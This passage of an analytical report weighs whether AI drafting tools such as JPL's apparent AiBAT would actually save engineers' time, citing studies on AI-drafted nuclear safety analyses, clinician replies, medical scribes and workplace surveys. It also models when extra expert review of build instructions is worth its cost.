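Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear laboratory, has estimated a much larger saving in writing a documented safety analysis, which sets out the hazards of a nuclear facility and how its operators will control them. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that used a pre-release Microsoft tool to write the first chapter of a preliminary analysis for DOME, a test facility for small reactors. The trial assumed that DOME would house a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The tool searched design descriptions and engineering calculations for relevant passages, and GPT-4o wrote the text.

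The laboratory's nuclear safety analysts judged the chapter an acceptable technical first draft. They estimated that starting from it would take about 50% less time than writing the document by hand.

They also found many faults. The chapter gave the reactor's thermal power as 600 megawatts, although DOME can only take reactors of up to 20 megawatts. It described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other reactor types. It contained few numbers and no tables, repeated itself, and included leftover prompt text and fragments of conversation between AI agents. In a section the team examined separately, the tool put the limit on leakage from the containment building at 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, while the design document puts it at 5,500.

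Correcting the leak rate would take seconds once someone had noticed the error, but noticing it means comparing the chapter's numbers with their sources. Most of the time spent on such an error is therefore in V, and a reviewer has to spend that time on the correct numbers too.

The 50% is the analysts' estimate. Nobody timed the work or wrote the same chapter by hand for comparison, although the report later calls the reduction "demonstrated". It is also unclear whether the analysts allowed for the time the team spent choosing source documents, writing prompts and adjusting settings. An organisation can spread that time over many similar documents, but it could be substantial for a single chapter.

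The estimate could also be too low for newer models. Sinha Roy and colleagues gave three systems the same prompt for one section and scored the results out of 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 and GPT-5.2 scored 3.3, compared with 2.5 for the Microsoft tool, and both newer models gave the correct leak rate. Better drafts should reduce the time spent fixing errors more than the time spent checking, because a reviewer doesn't know in advance which numbers are right.

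I would not expect a 50% saving to carry over to build instructions.

An overview chapter is mostly descriptive prose, which a model can write quickly, while a build instruction consists largely of values that someone has to check.

The US Air Force reports an even larger reduction, but only in the time to a first draft. Its AI Flight Test Assistant drafts test plans, hazard analyses and similar documents. Cloys reports in *From weeks to minutes* that one tester had a first draft in under two hours, after less than five minutes of human input, for a task that had taken more than 20 hours by hand. Engineers must still review and edit everything, but Cloys doesn't report how long that takes, so the net saving is unknown.

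### When editing takes longer than writing

A poor draft can take up more time than it saves. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, studied AI-drafted replies to patients' messages at Dartmouth. Software compared each draft with a clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have kept, deleted and added. The best models would have reduced editing by only 25% to 26%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model, about 80% of the draft had no match in the clinician's reply, and the draft covered only 43% of what the clinician wrote.

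Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts of messages to patients than they would spend writing their own. Tim Burdick, a physician and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages. He guesses that the benefit won't be substantial until physicians edit less than 30% of the drafts' content. The best models in the study were far from that level.

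About 144,000 of the study's 146,000 conversations were training data, and the three test sets contained only 300, 100 and 300 messages. The team also predicted the amount of editing but left measuring actual editing time to future work.

A low score doesn't always mean a bad draft. The team found that using one clinician's reply as another's draft would have reduced editing by only 24%, because clinicians answer the same message in different ways. Engineers have much less freedom, because a template fixes most of the wording and two authors working from the same drawing note should both write "item 5". AI-drafted build instructions should therefore need less editing than these replies.

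In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea, and the AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. To do that, the physician had to think through the case from the beginning, as an engineer would have to do to notice that a bonding step omits curing the adhesive.

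Drafts from newer systems may need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians expected drafts from two newer systems to take less effort to edit than those from Epic, a medical records company. But the comparison covered only 51 messages and didn't measure workload.

Timing studies of AI tools that write notes during medical appointments show how a large saving on drafting can shrink. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, which used simulated appointments, the tool reduced documentation time by 69%, but the appointments as a whole, including time to review and edit the notes, were not significantly shorter. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, observers timed nine clinicians in Singapore and found that documentation time fell by 15%, from 5.3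 to 4.5 minutes per consultation.

Measuring the time saved also requires a comparison group. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which time spent on notes fell by 0.5 minutes per appointment for those using AI and by 0.3 minutes for those who weren't, so the tool may account for only 0.2 minutes. Timing users is more reliable than asking them. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, cite a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they were faster.

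JPL could measure the net time saved by randomly assigning instructions to AI or manual drafting and logging the hours people spend writing, reviewing and later correcting each one. If the total time per instruction has a standard deviation of about four hours, detecting a saving of an hour and a half would take roughly 110 instructions of each kind. JPL writes that many in about eight working days.

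### Who gets the saved hours

Even if AiBAT saves time, that time doesn't automatically go to review. The tool saves time for authors, while QA is a separate organisation with its own staff. An author who finishes early could check a colleague's instruction, but more QA review would require someone to move money or people to QA.

Managers with other priorities would probably decide whether the time saved goes to more expert checking. According to *JPL Lays Off Another 550 Workers*, the California Institute of Technology, which runs JPL for NASA, bases the laboratory's staffing decisions largely on the funding it expects from NASA. *Further JPL Layoffs Amid Continued NASA Uncertainty* (The California Tech, 2025) reports that the October 2025 layoffs removed about 11% of the workforce, after cuts of more than 850 positions in 2024. Eos quotes JPL's director on the need for "a leaner infrastructure"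 and "fiscal discipline". None of these reports links the layoffs to AI, but a laboratory under this pressure has an obvious reason to use saved hours to cut costs, and it may have fewer experts left to do extra reviews.

In one study of other workplaces, chatbot users seem to have spent most of the time they saved on more work, and an employer could have directed some of that time to checking. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful. Among chatbot users, 85% said they put saved time into other job tasks, about 30% spent more time on the same task, and fewer than 10% took more breaks (some gave more than one answer). Payroll records showed no measurable change in hours or earnings.

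Some of the time saved may have gone to expert checking. Quality review, ethics and compliance made up 35% of the new AI-related work. But only about 8% to 18% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, depending on what their employer did to promote AI. The review work also included teachers detecting AI-written homework.

The results from South Korea are less encouraging. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers and found that AI reduced working time by an average of 3.8% among those who had used it in the previous week. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, almost zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the saved time as leisure on the job. But they measured the volume of output, so more careful checking would not have shown up as an increase.

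Saved time can also go into more work. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, found that physicians at one US health system who adopted AI note-writing had 0.8 more appointments a week than those who hadn't, although nobody required them to see more patients. The physicians chose whether to adopt the tool, so it may not have caused the whole difference. The equivalent at JPL would be each engineer writing more instructions, which would give reviewers more to read.

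BCG (2026), a consultancy that sells advice on adopting AI, reports that 42% of frontline workers who regularly use AI save at least a full workday a week, but 66% get little or no guidance on what to do with the time. In a survey by the consultancy EY, only 17% of employers said they were using the gains to cut staff, according to HRD's *Just 17% of employers reducing headcount amid AI gains*. CFO Dive quotes EY's view that companies get more value from reinvesting the gains, but also reports that US employers cited AI for 54,694 planned job cuts from January through November 2025.

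None of these surveys covered safety reviews. But they suggest that if JPL wants the saved time to go to checking, it should decide that before introducing the tool, because engineers and managers will otherwise find other uses for the time.

### When another hour of review is worth its cost

Another hour of review is worth paying for if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that an instruction still contains a serious error after the existing reviews, d is the chance that the extra hour finds it, L is the loss if it escapes, and c is the cost of the hour.

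Suppose that six in every 1,000 instructions still contain a serious error after two reviews. An extra hour of expert checking costs $120 per instruction and finds 30% of these errors. It pays for itself if a missed error would cost more than 120 / (0.006 × 0.3), or about $67,000. The hour prevents an average loss of $3.60 if a missed error would mean $2,000 of rework on a circuit board, and $1,800 if it would destroy a $1 million instrument. Checking every instruction for an extra hour would cost $840,000 a year and catch about 13 serious errors.

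The kind of review matters as much as the size of the loss. Repeated reviews of the same kind find fewer and fewer errors, so a third reader might find only 5% of those that remain. The loss would then have to exceed $400,000 to justify the hour of review.

A similar calculation applies to whether to adopt the tool at all. One extra escape a year costing $1.25 million, or 13 costing $100,000 each, would cancel the estimated annual saving. The $223 million that NASA had spent on NOAA N-Prime equals nearly 180 years of savings. This calculation leaves out injuries, which need a limit on their likelihood rather than a comparison with savings.

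### Reserving hours for dangerous steps

Spreading the saved time evenly would give each instruction an hour and a half of extra review, most of it on steps where an error would be cheap to fix. If 10% of JPL's instructions contain a step that could cause serious damage or injury, the same 10,400 hours would give each of those 700 instructions about 15 hours. Half the hours would still give each more than seven and leave $625,000 in savings.

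QA and safety engineers would first need to list the kinds of step that need extra review, such as lifting, pressurising, handling propellant, choosing a flight adhesive and anything that can't be undone. As with inspection points, they should do this without relying on the draft. Software could then flag those steps, and JPL could budget the review hours under QA instead of leaving them with the author's project.

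Reviewers should use the hours saved for checks that differ from the first two reviews. For the sensor job, an engineer could fill in the adhesive and cure before seeing the draft. Before a lift, the crew and an engineer could walk through the procedure at the hardware.

The reserve also needs protection, since managers under schedule pressure may cut review first. Hurried planning was one of the problems at N-Prime. JPL could require someone outside the project to approve any reduction. Its software could also block release until reviewers had recorded the result of each required check, because a reviewer can easily log an hour without doing much.

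The amount of review on these steps shouldn't depend on how much time AiBAT saves. Even if a trial found no net saving, a propellant procedure drafted by the model would still need the extra checks. JPL would then have to pay for them from another budget or have engineers write the procedure by hand.
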